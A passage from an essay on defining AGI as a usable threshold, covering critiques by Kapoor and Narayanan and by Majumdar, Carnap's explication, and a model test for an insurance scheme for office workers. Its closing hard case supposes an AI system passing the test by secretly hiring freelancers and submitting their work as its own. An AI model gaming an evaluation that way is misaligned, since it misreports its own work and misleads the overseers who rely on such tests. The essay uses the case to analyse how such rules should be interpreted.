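Kapoor and Narayanan raise a more basic doubt. They deny that AGI would be a milestone even if everyone agreed on a definition. Their argument has roughly these steps:

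1. A milestone matters only if reaching it gives people a reason to act.
2. AI changes the economy only as organisations adopt it, and the adoption of electricity, computers and the internet took decades.
3. A capable system is dangerous only if people also give it power, and they can choose not to.
4. So no level of capability brings sudden effects, and a declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act.

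They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it immediately affected the war and world politics. An AI system's effects depend on what people do with it after its release, so they think nobody can tell until much later whether it deserved to be called AGI.

They apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's charter. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test of the system can determine. This is a problem for definitions that depend on AI's effects, but less so for a threshold that specifies particular tasks and the conditions for doing them.

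The first step is also too strong if it means that a threshold is useful only where something suddenly changes. A driver's risk of crashing rises with every drink and doesn't jump at the legal limit. Lawmakers still need a limit, because the police must know when to stop someone from driving. A threshold for AI could be useful in the same way.

The second step is much more persuasive about productivity than about misuse. An accounting firm may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal who wants to break into a computer network needs only access to a capable model. This is why OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group from the start, rather than waiting to see how widely businesses adopted the model.

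As for power, Kapoor and Narayanan expect businesses to supervise AI out of self-interest, with help from regulators where necessary. Most businesses probably will. But one careless or malicious user is enough to cause some kinds of harm, so it isn't very reassuring that people in general can choose to keep control.

The two also concede that AI might speed up AI research without limit, which could have some sudden effects, and they want early-warning systems for this. An early-warning system needs some kind of threshold, but it needn't be one for AGI. They think an AI could count as AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without counting as AGI. Their argument is therefore a good one against treating the label "AGI" as a signal to act, but not against more specific thresholds.

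### A claimed proof that AGI has no absolute meaning

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to settle the matter with mathematics. He treats AGI as a relation between a system $A$ and several other things. These are a collection of tasks, a distribution $\mu$ that gives the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance $\Pi$, and a budget $B$ of computing power, time and other resources. To count as AGI, a system must meet nine conditions. The condition for breadth is

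$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The system must have a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of scoring $\theta$ or more on a randomly chosen task $\tau$. The other eight conditions cover learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining tasks, robustness, pursuing goals, using tools, judging its own reliability and obeying constraints.

His first result is that the same system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. Suppose a system always succeeds at desk work and always fails at physical work, and the breadth condition allows it to fail at up to 10% of tasks. The system meets the condition if 5% of the tasks are physical, but not if 15% are. The result is correct, but it follows almost immediately from defining AGI relative to a mix of tasks. Someone who thinks intelligence is a property of the system itself would reject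 that definition.

Majumdar also claims, too strongly, that for any system with some weakness, an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make it stop being AGI. His proof uses a change larger than the permitted failure rate $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 5% and a system currently fails 1% of the time, more than four percentage points of the mix would have to shift towards tasks it fails before it stopped being AGI. His proof that universal robustness is impossible has a similar gap, because it works only if no failures are permitted.

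Majumdar claims that no computer program can examine the code of every possible system and always determine correctly whether it is AGI. He bases this on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. Roughly, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It is doubtful that the theorem applies here, because Majumdar's systems have limited time and memory. Testers with a finite list of tasks could run the system on each one until its time ran out.

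Even if the theorem applies, a threshold doesn't require a perfect method that works for every conceivable system. Suppose testers draw 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed mix and a system completes 970 of them. They can then be more than 99% confident that it would complete over 95% of tasks from that mix. Courts and medical regulators accept much greater uncertainty.

Majumdar concludes that a predicted date for AGI is meaningless unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and how to evaluate them. This is good advice, but the objection doesn't apply to a threshold that specifies both.

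### Replacing a vague concept for a purpose

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for turning an inexact concept into an exact one, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The new concept should be exact, fruitful, as simple as possible, and similar to the old one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity keeps the new concept relevant, while the other requirements ensure it is an improvement. The two concepts can still differ considerably. For example, zoologists don't count whales as fish, although many people once did, and this makes "fish" much more useful for describing how animals are related and how their bodies work.

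Carnap's idea helps separate two questions about AGI. The first is whether the ordinary concept already contains a threshold that people could discover. It almost certainly doesn't, because it leaves many cases open and people rank its parts very differently. The second is whether people can set a threshold for a particular purpose. They can, just as lawmakers set an age of adulthood even though people mature gradually.

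The $100 billion profit threshold for AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on was fairly exact, but it was a bad definition because it had little to do with general intelligence. How precise a definition needs to be depends on its purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that a definition used for forecasting should be tied to measurable trends, while one meant only to give people a shared vocabulary can stay vague.

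### A model threshold

Suppose a parliament plans an insurance scheme that replaces part of the wages office workers lose to AI. It wants the scheme to open before many people lose their jobs, so it needs to know when AI *could* do most desk work, even if few employers use it yet. For this law only, "AGI" means a system that passes the following test.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Test | 2,000 new, unpublished tasks of the kinds that people did for pay at a desk in 2027, in proportion to the wages for each kind |
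| Pass mark | Reviewers accept at least 80% of the results, and the system costs no more than a professional would |
| Permitted human help | A person may explain the task and answer the system's questions, for up to 5% of the time a professional would need; nobody may correct the work |
| Judge | A public testing office with no financial ties to AI companies; three professionals review each result without knowing who produced it; a court hears appeals |
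| Date | Every January from 2028 to 2040, using the best systems on sale |
| Revision rule | The office announces changes a year ahead, publishes its reasons and never applies them to earlier results |
| Consequence | The insurance scheme opens within three months of a pass |

Like the ordinary concept of AGI, this definition is broad and compares systems with people. It drops physical work and consciousness, which don't affect whether an office worker needs this insurance. New tasks make it harder to train for the test. Because the office buys access to the systems itself, no company can delay the scheme by refusing to take part. The revision rule is based on *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which recommends recording changes and applying them only to future results.

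The limit allows two hours of human help on a task that would take a professional 40 hours. That is enough time to brief a new colleague, but not to do much of the work.

The threshold deliberately sets no minimum score for each occupation. Suppose desk work consisted of ten equally large occupations, and a system completed 95% of the tasks in nine of them and none in the tenth. It would score 85.5% and pass. With a minimum for each occupation, it would fail, and workers in the first nine occupations would have to wait for their insurance. However, a hospital deciding whether to let AI work unsupervised should set such a minimum.

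### Two hard cases

Togelius considered a similar definition of AGI as a system that can do 90% of economically important non-physical tasks as cheaply and as well as an average professional. He thought this was the most defensible definition but rejected it because the economy keeps changing. As machines took over work such as copying manuscripts and typesetting, people found new work that nobody had predicted.

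Suppose there are 100 equally valuable kinds of desk work in 2027, and AI can do 50 of them by 2031. Employers stop paying people for those 50, and the workers move to 50 new kinds of work, of which AI can do 10. AI then scores 50% on the 2027 list but 10% on a list updated for 2031, although it hasn't lost any ability. If the list were updated regularly, AI could take over one generation of jobs after another without ever reaching a threshold of 80%.

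The model avoids this by keeping the 2027 list, but AI might reach 80% on that list after most people had moved to jobs it couldn't do. The scheme would then open when few people needed it. That mistake would cost little, because the scheme pays only people who have lost income. Togelius also thinks that a definition tied to one year is too short-lived for such a grand concept. He is right if the aim is to say what AGI is, but the parliament only wants to protect people who had desk jobs when it passed the law.

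In the other, harder case, a system scores 82% in January 2031, and the office then discovers that for 6% of the tasks it hired people through a freelancing website and submitted their work as its own, while staying within the cost limit. Without those tasks it would have scored 76%. The rules let a person explain a task and forbid anyone to correct the work, but nobody thought to cover people the system hires. The company points out that human professionals hire freelancers too.

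The office can't change the rule for this result, because revisions apply only to later tests. It has to interpret the existing rule by its purpose, because the wording doesn't settle the matter, as Waismann would have expected. The parliament wanted to know whether AI could do desk work without people being paid to do it, and the freelancers were paid to do some of it. The office should therefore count their hours as human help. If that puts all of those tasks over the 5% limit, the system fails.

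The company will probably complain that the office has moved the goalposts, since the ruling turns a pass into a failure after the result is known. The office can answer that the parliament published its purpose before the test and that the same interpretation will apply to every company. It could not give that answer if the law had only promised insurance "when AGI arrives". The court would then have to decide whether a system that hires help can count as truly intelligent, which people could dispute indefinitely.
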